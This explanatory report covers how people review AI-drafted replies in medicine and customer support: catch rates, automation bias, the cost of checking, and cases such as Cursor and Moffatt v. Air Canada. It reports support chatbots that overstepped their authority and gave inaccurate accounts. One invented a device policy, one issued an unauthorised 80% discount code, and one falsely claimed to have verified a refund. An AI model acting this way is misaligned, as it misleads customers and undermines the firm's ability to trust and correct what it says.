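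By this estimate, the best models would cut editing by 25% to 26% compared with starting without a draft. Standard models also tended to answer before asking enough questions. They asked about symptoms in 2% of replies and included a treatment plan in 82%, while clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% and included a plan in 19%. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug was worried about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

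The July 2026 announcement says physicians may spend more time editing a draft than writing their own reply. That is possible, but the study did not time anyone, and the hospital network had not used the models on live messages. Dartmouth leaves measuring editing time to future work.

Many edits don't mean that a draft is wrong, either. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it would have cut editing by only 24%, slightly less than the best AI drafts would have. Doctors disagree about what to include, such as whether to tell patients what to do if they get worse, so a lot of edits must reflect preference.

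The estimate also assumes that clinicians would edit a draft until it matched what they would have written unaided. The Boston oncologists didn't do this. They turned 169-word drafts into 160-word replies, although the replies they wrote themselves had averaged 34 words. Real clinicians may therefore edit less than the Dartmouth figures imply and leave in material they would never have written themselves.

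### How can clinicians reject most drafts and still miss errors?

The live pilots mostly show how often clinicians start from a draft, while the Biro exercise shows how often physicians correct an error when asked to review and edit a draft. A doctor can discard four drafts out of five because they are too long or have the wrong tone, and still overlook a mistake in the fifth. If doctors discard the obviously bad drafts, a larger share of the errors in the remaining drafts may be hard to see.

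Ignoring drafts also protects patients, even when no one catches an error. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 drafts and 70 are dangerous, roughly the share in the Boston study. If clinicians use 20% of the drafts, chosen without regard to quality, they will start from 14 dangerous ones. If they miss two-thirds of those, as in the Biro exercise, about nine dangerous replies will reach patients. Of the other 61, clinicians will have caught only about five and never used 56, so counting all 61 as catches would give a misleading catch rate of 87%.

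If the same clinicians used 80% of the drafts and checked them no better, about 37 dangerous replies would go out. These figures combine results from different studies, so they illustrate how harm can rise with use but do not predict what any hospital would see. A low rate of harm in an early pilot could therefore be due to clinicians using few drafts as much as to good checking.

Edits can be equally misleading. Physicians in San Diego kept the AI's pleasantries but made substantive changes, which suggests they engaged with the content. But in the Biro exercise, some physicians changed a draft and still sent the error. To tell these cases apart, a hospital or firm would have to check whether the edit fixed the error.

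### What carries over to customer support

Errors are easy to miss in support work for the same reasons as in the clinicians' task. The reviewer reads a fluent reply under time pressure, most drafts are acceptable, and the mistake may be a missing fact or an outdated rule. Support reviewers also seem likely to drift toward the draft, since that tendency doesn't depend on anything specific to medicine.

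The catch rate may not carry over to customer support. A refund period has one correct answer, and a human agent who handles returns all day may recognize a wrong one instantly, whereas a doctor has to judge whether vague symptoms are urgent. But doctors have years of training, and many support agents are new to the job. Clinicians in the Dutch study typically spent about two and a half minutes on a reply when they kept a good part of the draft. Agents on Taobao spent only seconds, though the suggestions were much shorter. It would be a mistake to assume that support agents catch one-third of wrong drafts, or that they do much better.

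Support agents also have less protection against wrong drafts because they ignore or rewrite drafts less often. Agents at the American software firm followed suggestions about twice as often as Stanford's clinicians started from drafts, and Taobao's agents seldom edited the drafts they used.

The closest thing to a test of whether support agents catch errors is the crude comparison on Taobao between suggestions that matched the customer's recorded problem and those that did not. Ni and colleagues also split this comparison by the agents' earlier ratings. The lowest-rated fifth of agents used 40.4% of the matching suggestions and 37.0% of the mismatched ones, while the highest-rated fifth used 19.7% and 15.5%.

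Top agents were therefore less than half as likely to send a customer a mismatched suggestion. Most of that difference came from their using fewer suggestions of every kind. If a firm persuaded them to use drafts as often as their weakest colleagues, without improving how they choose between good and bad ones, it would lose most of that protection.

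## Why does checking weaken as drafts improve?

A firm can try to send fewer wrong replies by improving its checking or its drafts, but better drafts can weaken checking. When almost every draft is right, reviewers have less reason to look closely and less practice at finding mistakes, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to see. If the share of mistakes they catch falls far enough, customers get as many wrong replies as before.

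No study appears to have measured the share of errors that the same support agents catch before and after an upgrade to the AI that drafts their replies. The evidence comes from people doing similar work, such as recruiters and radiologists, and from arithmetic about the value of checking.

### How much can weaker checking undo?

Suppose an AI gets a share p of its drafts wrong, and the human agent catches a share d of the wrong ones. The share of all drafts that are sent with errors is then p(1 − d). The figures below are illustrative.

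| Drafts that are wrong (p) | Catch rate (d) | Wrong replies sent per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 15 |
| 2% | 70% | 6 |
| 2% | 25% | 15 |
| 2% | 20% | 16 |
| 1% | 0% | 10 |

At an error rate of 5%, 50 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong. Reviewers stop 35 of them, or 70%, and 15 get through. If a better model cuts the errors to 20 and reviewers still catch 70%, only 6 get through. But if the catch rate drops to 20%, 16 get through, one more than before the upgrade. The break-even catch rate is 25%, at which 15 errors get through, the same number as before.

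Weaker checking can't always cancel the gain from better drafts. With an error rate of 1%, customers get fewer wrong replies than they did at 5%, even if nobody checks. When the error rate falls from 5% to 2%, more wrong replies can go out only if reviewers were catching more than 60% of errors before, so the danger is greatest for firms whose reviewers do their job well. The physicians in the Biro exercise caught about a third. At that rate, about 33 wrong replies per 1,000 would go out before the upgrade, and at most 20 after it.

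### Attention and rare errors

People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to make two kinds of mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow the machine's output and discount evidence against it. Complacency is a failure to look for that evidence. A human agent who has the 30-day policy open and still sends the draft promising 60 days shows automation bias, while one who never opens the policy is complacent.

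Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and explained both in terms of attention. They found that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Support agents often work this way. An agent with three chats open may have two customers waiting for answers that only the agent can write, while the draft in the third chat looks finished. Taobao's agents used slightly fewer drafts when they were busier, but they may also have read the drafts less carefully.

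Errors may also be easier to miss because they are rare. Psychologists have found this in visual search, where people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a finding by Wolfe and colleagues that people are far more likely to miss a target when it seldom appears. Later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking for hazards, and it has proved hard to reduce.

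*Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% when the same cancers appeared in a set with many others. The miss rate was two and a half times as high in the clinic. In the refund firm's case, the miss rate would have to rise by the same factor, from 30% to 75%, to cancel an improvement in drafts from 5% wrong to 2%. But the difference in cancer rates between the two settings was much larger than this drop in draft errors, so rarity alone would probably cancel only part of the gain.

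Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people often knew the target was there but answered too fast, and that they caught many of their mistakes when they could correct their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. A support agent who answered too fast might notice a wrong refund period just after clicking send, while an agent whose mind had wandered would not.

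*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the rare-target finding to AI output and concludes that very accurate output could take more effort to verify than less accurate output. That is possible, but a tumour is somewhere on the image, whereas an incorrect sentence such as "you have 60 days" doesn't look wrong. To catch the error, an agent who doesn't know the policy has to decide to look it up. The rarity of errors probably affects that decision more than it affects what the agent sees.

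### Less effort for a better AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the best-known experiment on how AI quality affects effort, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international skills survey, so the right answers were known.

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI systems. One system was right about 75% of the time, another about 85%, and the third almost always. The instructions gave the accuracy of each recruiter's system. Recruiters practised on 12 applications, with feedback after each, and the main results come from the other 32. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The table leaves out the near-perfect system, which recruiters could simply have followed.

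| Estimated result | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | n/a | 53% | 74% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the better AI followed it more and spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the weaker one, but about as long as recruiters who had no AI. These times are as consistent with the weaker AI keeping people unusually alert as with good AI putting them to sleep, as the title suggests. Recruiters with the weaker AI didn't open noticeably more of each application despite the extra time. In support work, that might look like an agent reading a doubtful draft twice without opening the policy.

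The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point scale that also took recruiters' confidence into account, those with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this result would replicate. The instructions also described the two systems in slightly different words, so the percentages may not have caused the difference. Collins is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort, which matter most here.

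Dell'Acqua's mathematical model explains why even sensible people might put less effort into checking. In the model, checking always reveals the right answer but takes effort, so the reviewer checks only when the chance that the AI is wrong is large enough to justify it. The reviewer always checks a useless AI and never checks a perfect one, and is always right in both cases. Between these extremes, the reviewer accepts some confident recommendations that turn out to be wrong, so a better AI can lead to worse decisions.

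### Who gains from a check?

The same reasoning applies to a support agent's time. Suppose, again for illustration, that 2% of drafts are wrong, a check takes 30 seconds and catches 70% of errors, and each wrong reply later takes up 10 minutes of the agent's time. On average, a check would save the agent 2% × 70% × 600 seconds, or 8.4 seconds. That is less than the 30 seconds the check takes, so the agent would lose time by checking.

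The firm may see the check differently. If a wrong reply takes up 60 minutes of staff time because the returns department, a second agent and a manager all get involved, the same check saves about 50 seconds, so the firm should want it. Neither calculation includes the customer's losses.

Ten minutes may even overstate the time the agent loses. The customer with the headphones finds out about the mistake a week later and will probably reach someone else when she complains. In that case, the agent who sent the wrong reply loses no time to the mistake, and any check takes time without saving that agent any.

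With these numbers, checking saves the agent time overall only if more than about 7% of drafts are wrong, but it benefits the firm if more than about 1.2% are. Between those two rates, the firm wants checks that its agents have no personal reason to make, and the error rate can fall into that range as the AI improves. Suppose it falls from 8% to 6%. At 8%, a check still saves the agent more time than it takes, so agents keep checking and 24 wrong replies per 1,000 get through. At 6%, a check takes more time than it saves, so an agent who thinks only of their own time stops checking, and 60 per 1,000 get through.

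Agents don't calculate like this, and many will check drafts out of professional pride or concern for the customer. But handling-time targets also push them to check less. An agent who sends 100 drafts a day and checks each one for 30 seconds spends 50 minutes checking. If 2% of the drafts are wrong, this stops one or two errors a day. The 50 minutes immediately reduce the agent's chats per hour, but the complaints that checking prevents don't appear in anyone's statistics.

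A firm could pay agents to check, but research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, found that this gets much more expensive as AI becomes more reliable. As a simplified example, suppose the firm pays a bonus for every correct reply. At an error rate of 2%, checking raises the agent's chance of getting the bonus by only 1.4 percentage points. To make up for 30 seconds of checking, the bonus would have to be worth about 36 minutes' pay per reply, and the firm would owe it on 98% of replies even if nobody checked. At an error rate of 5%, about 14 minutes' pay would be enough.

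#### When reviewers can check a little less

The jump from 24 wrong replies to 60 happens because the agent either does the whole check or skips it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models reviewers who can choose how long to look. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. The share of drafts that are still wrong is therefore p·e^(−V/κ), and each extra minute of checking finds fewer errors than the one before.

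Finding an error before it is sent saves c − R minutes, where c is the time lost later if it is sent and R is the time needed to repair it now. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save only a minute. At that point, the sent-error rate is κ/(c − R). This formula doesn't include the AI's own error rate, so a better AI makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the errors customers receive until its error rate falls below κ/(c − R), where checking is no longer worthwhile.

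If a support firm has a κ of 30 seconds and a c − R of 60 minutes, its ideal sent-error rate is 30 ÷ 3,600, or about 8 per 1,000. Reaching that rate takes 75 seconds of checking per draft if 10% of drafts are wrong, and 26 seconds if 2% are wrong. An agent who bears only 10 of those 60 minutes would stop checking once the share of wrong drafts fell to 5%.

In this model, improving the AI can cause reviewers to let more errors through only if they underestimate its error rate. Reviewers who believe the AI makes a tenth of its actual errors, but still do some checking, let through ten times as many errors as reviewers who know the true rate. They also finish sooner, so a firm that measures only time would wrongly consider them more productive.

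Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of those briefs, and in none when the stated rate was accurate. The reviewer also tended to check everything or nothing, which is closer to the sudden jump than to the gradual model. The experiment used one AI model with explicit costs, so it tests the logic but doesn't show how people behave.

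Looking up a refund period is also mostly all or nothing. An agent who gives up after searching for the right article for 10 seconds has learned nothing about the draft.

### Errors that read well

Even a reviewer who works as hard as before may catch fewer errors, because a better AI can leave fewer clues that something is wrong. A clumsy draft that misunderstands the question makes the agent suspicious of its facts, while a polished draft can contain a factual error without raising suspicion. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models state invented facts in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones, and that people can mistake polish for reliability.

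References can mislead in the same way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A draft that promised 60 days and linked to the firm's old returns article would look better supported than one without a link. Even with a genuine link and an exact quotation, the customer would still be refused her refund.

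Some errors are omissions, so nothing in the draft reveals them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal drafting, distinguishes these from errors in the text, such as an invented citation. To find a missing authority, a lawyer has to do the research again. The same problem arises when a support draft correctly says "30 days" but omits the exception for faulty goods. Yet omissions may not be much harder for people to catch than other errors. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians in the Biro exercise caught roughly a quarter to a third of each kind.

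AI help also tends to be least useful on the questions the AI gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right, but by only about 5 points where it was wrong, and that smaller gain could have been chance. When people saw the AI's answers directly, they adopted the wrong ones more often than not.

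Better presentation doesn't necessarily make checking more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for people checking a series of steps that software had carried out on a computer. The display showed the task's requirements and the software's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

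### Losing track of the policy

An agent who knows that the refund period is 30 days can spot a draft that states it wrongly in a second, without looking anything up. In Lijo's model, this knowledge lowers κ. If agents lose it, every check takes longer and becomes less worthwhile.

Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. They add that people who learn a job with AI may never develop the skills. A new support agent who has always had AI drafts may have answered hundreds of refund questions without reading the returns policy.

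Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of mental arithmetic, which people could safely lose because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and mistakes usually have minor consequences. Checking a refund period is a narrow skill too, but a drafting system that relies on outdated articles is less dependable than a calculator.

Agents can also learn from drafts, as the outages at the American software firm suggest. Loss of knowledge has the least direct evidence in customer support of any explanation for weaker checking.

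Policy changes may be the harder case. Agents who look up the rules may notice when one changes. If they rely on drafts instead, their memory can go out of date along with the articles. An experienced agent who learned the 60-day rule years ago would find that the incorrect draft matched what they remembered.

### Is it sensible to stop checking good drafts?

Checking less as drafts improve is reasonable up to a point, because every check takes time that an agent could spend on another customer. Below some error rate, that time is worth more than the losses it prevents. With the illustrative costs above, 30-second checks are no longer worth their cost once fewer than about 1.2% of drafts are wrong.

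Reviewers can also make decisions worse. Collins points out that the recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time made the right decision in only about 74% of cases. They must have replaced more correct recommendations than wrong ones, and would have done better by always following the AI. The catch rate doesn't measure this harm, and a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) therefore recommends counting false alarms as well as misses.

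Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they turn a share f of the correct drafts into wrong replies, the sent-error rate becomes p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f. Checking then results in more wrong replies than sending the drafts unchecked if f is above a certain limit, and that limit falls as drafts improve. With d at 70%, the limit is about 3.7% when p is 5% and about 1.4% when p is 2%.

The objection is weak because it requires somebody to know how good the drafts are. Lijo gives a rule of thumb for how many drafts a firm has to examine to be 95% confident that the error rate is below some threshold. The number is about three divided by the threshold, and none of the drafts can contain an error. For a threshold of 1.2%, that means about 250 drafts, all of the same kind. An agent can't do this from memory, because they would count every draft with an error they missed as correct.

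An overall error rate can also mislead when errors are concentrated in one topic. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, but 15 of the errors are among the 100 drafts about refunds, because the returns policy has just changed. Checking those 100 drafts would take 50 minutes and catch 10 or 11 errors, while checking the other 900 would take seven and a half hours and catch three or four. If the firm loses 60 minutes per error, it should want agents to check the refund drafts and skip the rest. Even an agent who loses only 10 minutes per error would gain from checking the refund drafts.

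Skipping checks therefore makes sense only if agents can tell which drafts don't need them. The crude comparison of matching and mismatched suggestions on Taobao gives little reason to think they can.

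## What changes when the AI replies and a human stands behind it?

If human agents rarely change the AI's drafts, a firm may let the AI send replies itself. People usually stay involved, but their job changes. Some supervise several chatbot conversations at once, some take over when the chatbot gets stuck, and some do work that the firm presents as the AI's. Supervisors and agents who take over often see a wrong reply only after the customer has read it.

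### One supervisor, many chats

A supervisor can stop the customer with the headphones from relying on "60 days" only by reading the chatbot's reply, recognizing the mistake and stepping in before the customer posts the parcel. How likely that is depends partly on how many other chats the supervisor is watching.

In the Taobao test of chatbot supervision, Wang and colleagues report that the average chat lasted 462 seconds and had 7.24 rounds of messages, so the customer got a reply about every 64 seconds. Each round contained about 28 words from the service side, which take about 7 seconds to read at an assumed four words a second. The table gives a rough estimate of the time left after reading each reply if a supervisor divides their attention equally among chats and does nothing else.

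| Chats at once | Seconds available per reply | Seconds left after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 57 |
| 3 | 21 | 14 |
| 5 | 13 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | None |
| 30 | 2 | None |

With three chats, the supervisor has 14 seconds to spare, too little for a 30-second policy check on every reply. With ten, they can't read all the replies, let alone what the customers write. In practice they would probably have even less time, because chatbots answer faster than people. Chats that Taobao's chatbot finished alone took about half as long as similar chats with a human. At that pace, the supervisor would have about half as much time per reply.

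Takeovers take even more time. Workers took over 65% of the AI-handled chats on Taobao and then handled roughly 60% of the rounds. An average chat takes 248 seconds of a worker's active time, so a takeover might need about 150. At those rates, takeovers alone would take up all of a supervisor's time at about five simultaneous chats. If a better chatbot needed a takeover in 10% of chats, the limit would rise to about 31. A firm that set workloads at these limits would leave its supervisors no time to watch, so they would miss any mistake that didn't prompt a takeover.

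Good data on actual workloads are hard to find. *Advising Agent for Service-Providing Live-Chat Operators* (2021) describes bank staff who served two to four customers at once but had no chatbot to supervise. Taobao's workers had about three chats open on average, but the chatbot handled few of them. The 302 workers with access to it supervised 11,507 of its chats in 17 days, or about two per worker per day. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people supervise an occasional chatbot conversation alongside their own customers, not when they watch 30.

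Vendors describe much larger workloads. ASAPP, which sells AI for customer service, says one person can support "several" AI conversations per minute. In a staffing scenario that it calls illustrative, people working this way handle nearly three times as many cases per hour as traditional agents. If "several" means three, each conversation gets 20 seconds. ASAPP describes these exchanges as short consultations, which could work well when the AI detects that it needs help, but a chatbot that is confident about the 60 days is unlikely to request one.

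#### What sets off the alarm

One of the two algorithms that alerted Taobao's workers looked for signs of frustration in the customer's messages, and the other looked for requests that had moved beyond what the chatbot could handle. Neither would be likely to flag the headphones chat, where a contented customer got a clear answer to an ordinary question. Such alarms draw supervisors toward angry customers and difficult requests, and so away from contented customers who have been misinformed.

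Pay may have shifted workers' attention in the same direction. For chats they handled themselves, workers earned a rate per chat multiplied by a quality bonus. For chats suitable for the AI, Wang and colleagues describe pay based on volume alone, whether the AI or a human resolved the problem. Workers with the chatbot gave their own customers more attention. They switched away from those chats less often, and their ratings on them rose by 0.09 points on a five-point scale. The researchers rightly count this as a benefit of handing routine work to AI, but they don't report how closely the same workers watched the chatbot.

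### Approving first or stepping in afterwards

A supervised chatbot's replies go out unless someone intervenes. If 20 of every 1,000 replies are wrong, all 20 reach customers unless someone happens to take over first. A supervisor who reads a third of the replies and recognizes 70% of the errors among them would correct four or five of the 20.

A correction helps the customer less the later it comes. If she is still in the chat, she is only briefly disappointed. If she has already posted the headphones, she has paid for postage and must wait to get them back. A firm that uses supervision should therefore measure both how many errors it corrects and how long they stand before someone corrects them.

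When a human must approve replies before they are sent, customers wait longer, and reviewers may stop checking what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues point out that supervisors who only watch tend to lose track of the situation and then have to catch up quickly when something goes wrong. Much of the recent evidence they cite comes from programmers overseeing AI, but a support worker who joins a chat at the sixth message faces much the same task.

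Firms can use different methods for different replies. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a research system that chats with online scammers. It sends routine replies automatically after a random delay, and holds riskier ones, such as answers to a request for a selfie, until a person approves them. A support firm could similarly hold any reply that promises a refund. The delay is meant to make the software seem human, but in customer support a short delay would also give a supervisor time to stop a message. For new conversations, however, the research system lets reviewers approve several replies at once, and in a busy support team this could easily lead to people approving replies without checking them properly.

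### Does stepping in repair the damage?

On Taobao, the effect of giving workers a chatbot to supervise depended on the customer's problem. In chats suitable for the AI, it lowered customer ratings by 0.41 points compared with the control group. The main analysis found no clear change in the share of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days, but an hour-by-hour version found a rise of 2.5 percentage points.

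Wang and colleagues then sorted the AI-handled chats by how they went and compared each group with similar chats that a human had handled from the start.

| What happened | Share of AI-handled chats | Length | Rating | Customers who came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody took over | 35% | 48% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |
| Algorithm flagged a request beyond the chatbot | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
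| Worker took over unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3.2 points fewer (weak evidence) |
| Algorithm flagged frustration | 9% | 50% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points more |

(The researchers' model uses the logarithm of chat length, and the paper reads its coefficients directly as percentages. It therefore reports that chats without a takeover were 64.6% shorter. The table converts the coefficients.)

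Human agents could rescue a chat when the chatbot had reached its limits, though this took some extra time. They did much worse when the customer was already annoyed. The researchers think this is mainly because the frustration alert tended to trigger late in the chat. Agents also seemed to try less hard by then. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with about 10 in the other takeovers, and took the initiative in 44% of chats instead of about 57%, although they were just as empathetic.

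But the comparison probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers matched chats on the customer's first message, among other things, but not on what happened later. Every customer in the last row became frustrated, while many in the matched chats presumably stayed calm. Some of the gap in ratings would therefore remain even if every takeover went perfectly. Workers who stepped in unprompted may also have picked chats they thought they could save.

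That objection doesn't explain the first row. These customers never set off an alarm, never had a worker step in, and came back no more often than others, yet they rated the service almost a full point lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that they disliked the chatbot's way of communicating. Whatever the reason, neither the alarms nor the supervisors detected their dissatisfaction.

### What the human agent inherits

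A human agent who takes over from a chatbot inherits the conversation history, the customer's mood, and whatever the chatbot has already told the customer. In an example from the paper's appendix, a customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. After seeing a screenshot, the chatbot replied that it had checked the refund and found no problem. A human agent took over and asked whether the order number was right, while the customer was asking where the money was. The agent then found that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid back the rest.

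The human agent was right to check again instead of trusting the chatbot's "verification". But checking and reading the earlier conversation both take time. The 21% increase in the table isn't a measure of how much time agents lose to missing context, because it also includes the time the chatbot spent before the handoff. A direct test would be to ask human agents, just after a handoff, what the customer wants and what the chatbot has promised. A simpler test would be to count how often customers have to repeat themselves. Neither Wang and colleagues nor the vendors described earlier report such a test.

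In the refund example, the customer kept complaining, which gave the human agent a reason to look. Suppose instead that the customer with the headphones accepts the 60 days and asks for a return label, which the chatbot can't provide. It hands her to a human agent with a summary such as "Customer is returning headphones within the 60-day period and needs a label." The summary is a fair account of the chat, but it presents the chatbot's mistake as background information. If the agent sends the label, the customer will reasonably think a person has confirmed the refund.

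Who should own the false statement then? It was the firm's from the moment the chatbot sent it in the firm's name. The human agent becomes answerable for it too on repeating it or acting on it, provided they had the time and information to check. It would be unfair to go further and make the agent answer for everything the chatbot said. Where fixed procedures limit what agents can offer, as on Taobao, an agent who takes over may have to break the chatbot's promise and take the blame for it, without any power to keep it. (Whether the law makes the firm keep the promise is a separate question.)

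Sometimes a human has to deal with a promise the AI made, even though the AI never handed over the conversation. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a shop whose chatbot created a code for an 80% discount, which it had no authority to give. The shop's system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on a large order and wrote the code in the comments. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code was invalid.

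### The Cursor incident

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers made by the company Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. When one of them emailed customer support, a chatbot replied under the name "Sam". It said that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek, but no such policy existed.

The customer had little reason to doubt the answer, because it came from the official support address under a person's name and explained exactly what users were seeing. It also made a fault look like deliberate company policy, which could lead customers to leave when they might otherwise have reported the logouts and waited for a fix.

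Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and that users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. It is unclear how many cancelled. Cofounder Michael Truell eventually wrote on Reddit that there was no such policy, blamed an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot", apologized, and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

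Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes a report in The Register that the company refunded the customer and said it would label AI replies to support emails. The company also described AI as the "first filter" for such emails. People were therefore available behind the chatbot, but they would see only the questions it didn't answer, and it had answered this one. The company corrected the error because customers discussed it in public. If the chatbot had invented a rule for one customer's refund, nobody else would have had a reason to object.

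Labelling Sam as an AI might have prompted the customer to ask for a person, and it would have removed a separate grievance, but it wouldn't have made the policy true. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticized Cursor for letting users think Sam was human, and added that an AI can't take responsibility for its mistakes, so the company has to.

Cursor continued to use automated support. In December 2025, Truell said that an internal AI help desk handled 80% of employees' support tickets (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). A chatbot's mistakes are less risky when its users are employees, since they can usually ask a colleague whether a policy is real.

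### People presented as software

Cursor's customers thought they were dealing with a person, whereas in two American cases from 2025, companies passed off human work as AI.

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders and told investors that the system eliminated human order taking. But according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version built on Presto's own technology turned the customer's speech into text, and off-site workers, mostly in the Philippines and India, entered every order by hand. In a more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, people still entered about 70% of orders.

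Presto nevertheless reported that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention. It counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order entered entirely by a worker in the Philippines counted as needing none. In January 2023, one executive objected internally that investors weren't being told that the AI was doing "NONE of the work". A support vendor could produce an equally misleading figure by counting a chat as resolved by its chatbot whenever the firm's own agents weren't involved, even if a contractor was.

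In January 2025, the SEC ordered Presto to stop violating securities law. It imposed no fine after considering the company's finances, and Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. By then Presto had disclosed the workers' role. *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, from Restaurant Business, reports its chief executive's earlier argument that people stepped in too often, which made the AI look less capable than it was and kept it from learning from unusual orders. Letting the AI fail may be tolerable at a drive-through, where customers can usually see at the window that a burger is wrong, but a customer who is told the wrong refund period can't see the mistake.

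The other case concerns Nate, a shopping app that promised to use AI to complete purchases on any retailer's website. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC filed a civil suit. The claims in both cases are unproven allegations. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) says that the app's true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center completed purchases by hand. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Saniger told an investor in February 2020 that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and that he had engineers stand by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through. Nate raised over $42 million and closed in January 2023, several months after a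 news article cast doubt on its use of AI.

#### Telling a machine what you would not tell a person

Both cases are about investors who lost money or lacked information, but hidden human work can also harm customers, even if every order and answer is correct. Nate's app was supposed to enter users' billing and shipping details for them. If contractors completed the purchases, they presumably saw what each user was buying and where it was going, though the user thought only software was involved.

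Customers might tell a chatbot things they would be embarrassed to tell a stranger, such as that they are returning clothes because of an operation or need the refund to pay a debt. If a human worker is reading the conversation, the harm happens as soon as the worker sees the message, and the firm can't undo it with a refund or a corrected reply. The customer is harmed even if the worker never gossips about the information or misuses it, though either would make the harm worse.

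Firms store chatbot conversations, so it is fair to say that customers should expect staff might read them later. But a small chance that an employee will look at a record someday is different from a contractor reading each message as it arrives, and customers can't weigh either risk without knowing about it. A customer who is promised nothing still has a weaker complaint than one who is told that no human is involved.

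Supervised chatbots raise the same concern if the customer doesn't know about the supervisor. A firm can hide card numbers and addresses from its supervisors, but supervisors can't judge whether a refund answer is right without seeing what the customer bought, when, and often why she wants to return it.

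## Who is responsible for a wrong reply: the firm, the human agent or the vendor?

The customer with the headphones will usually have a claim against the firm, whoever or whatever wrote the reply. The firm may be able to pass some of the cost to the vendor, or to the contractor that employs the human agent. The agent seldom has to pay anyone but may lose a bonus or a job. Each party's responsibility depends on different facts, so a firm can owe a customer money for a wrong reply even when the agent was not to blame.

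### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed flights between Vancouver and Toronto after a grandmother's death, and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page stating that the policy didn't apply once travel was complete. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused it.

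Moffatt also dealt with people at the airline. On the day of the first booking, a representative said by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, though there is no evidence that they discussed applying for it afterwards. In February 2023, a representative admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still had no refund.

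In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, treated a customer's dispute with the airline as negligent misrepresentation. To win on that basis, a customer has to show that the business owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

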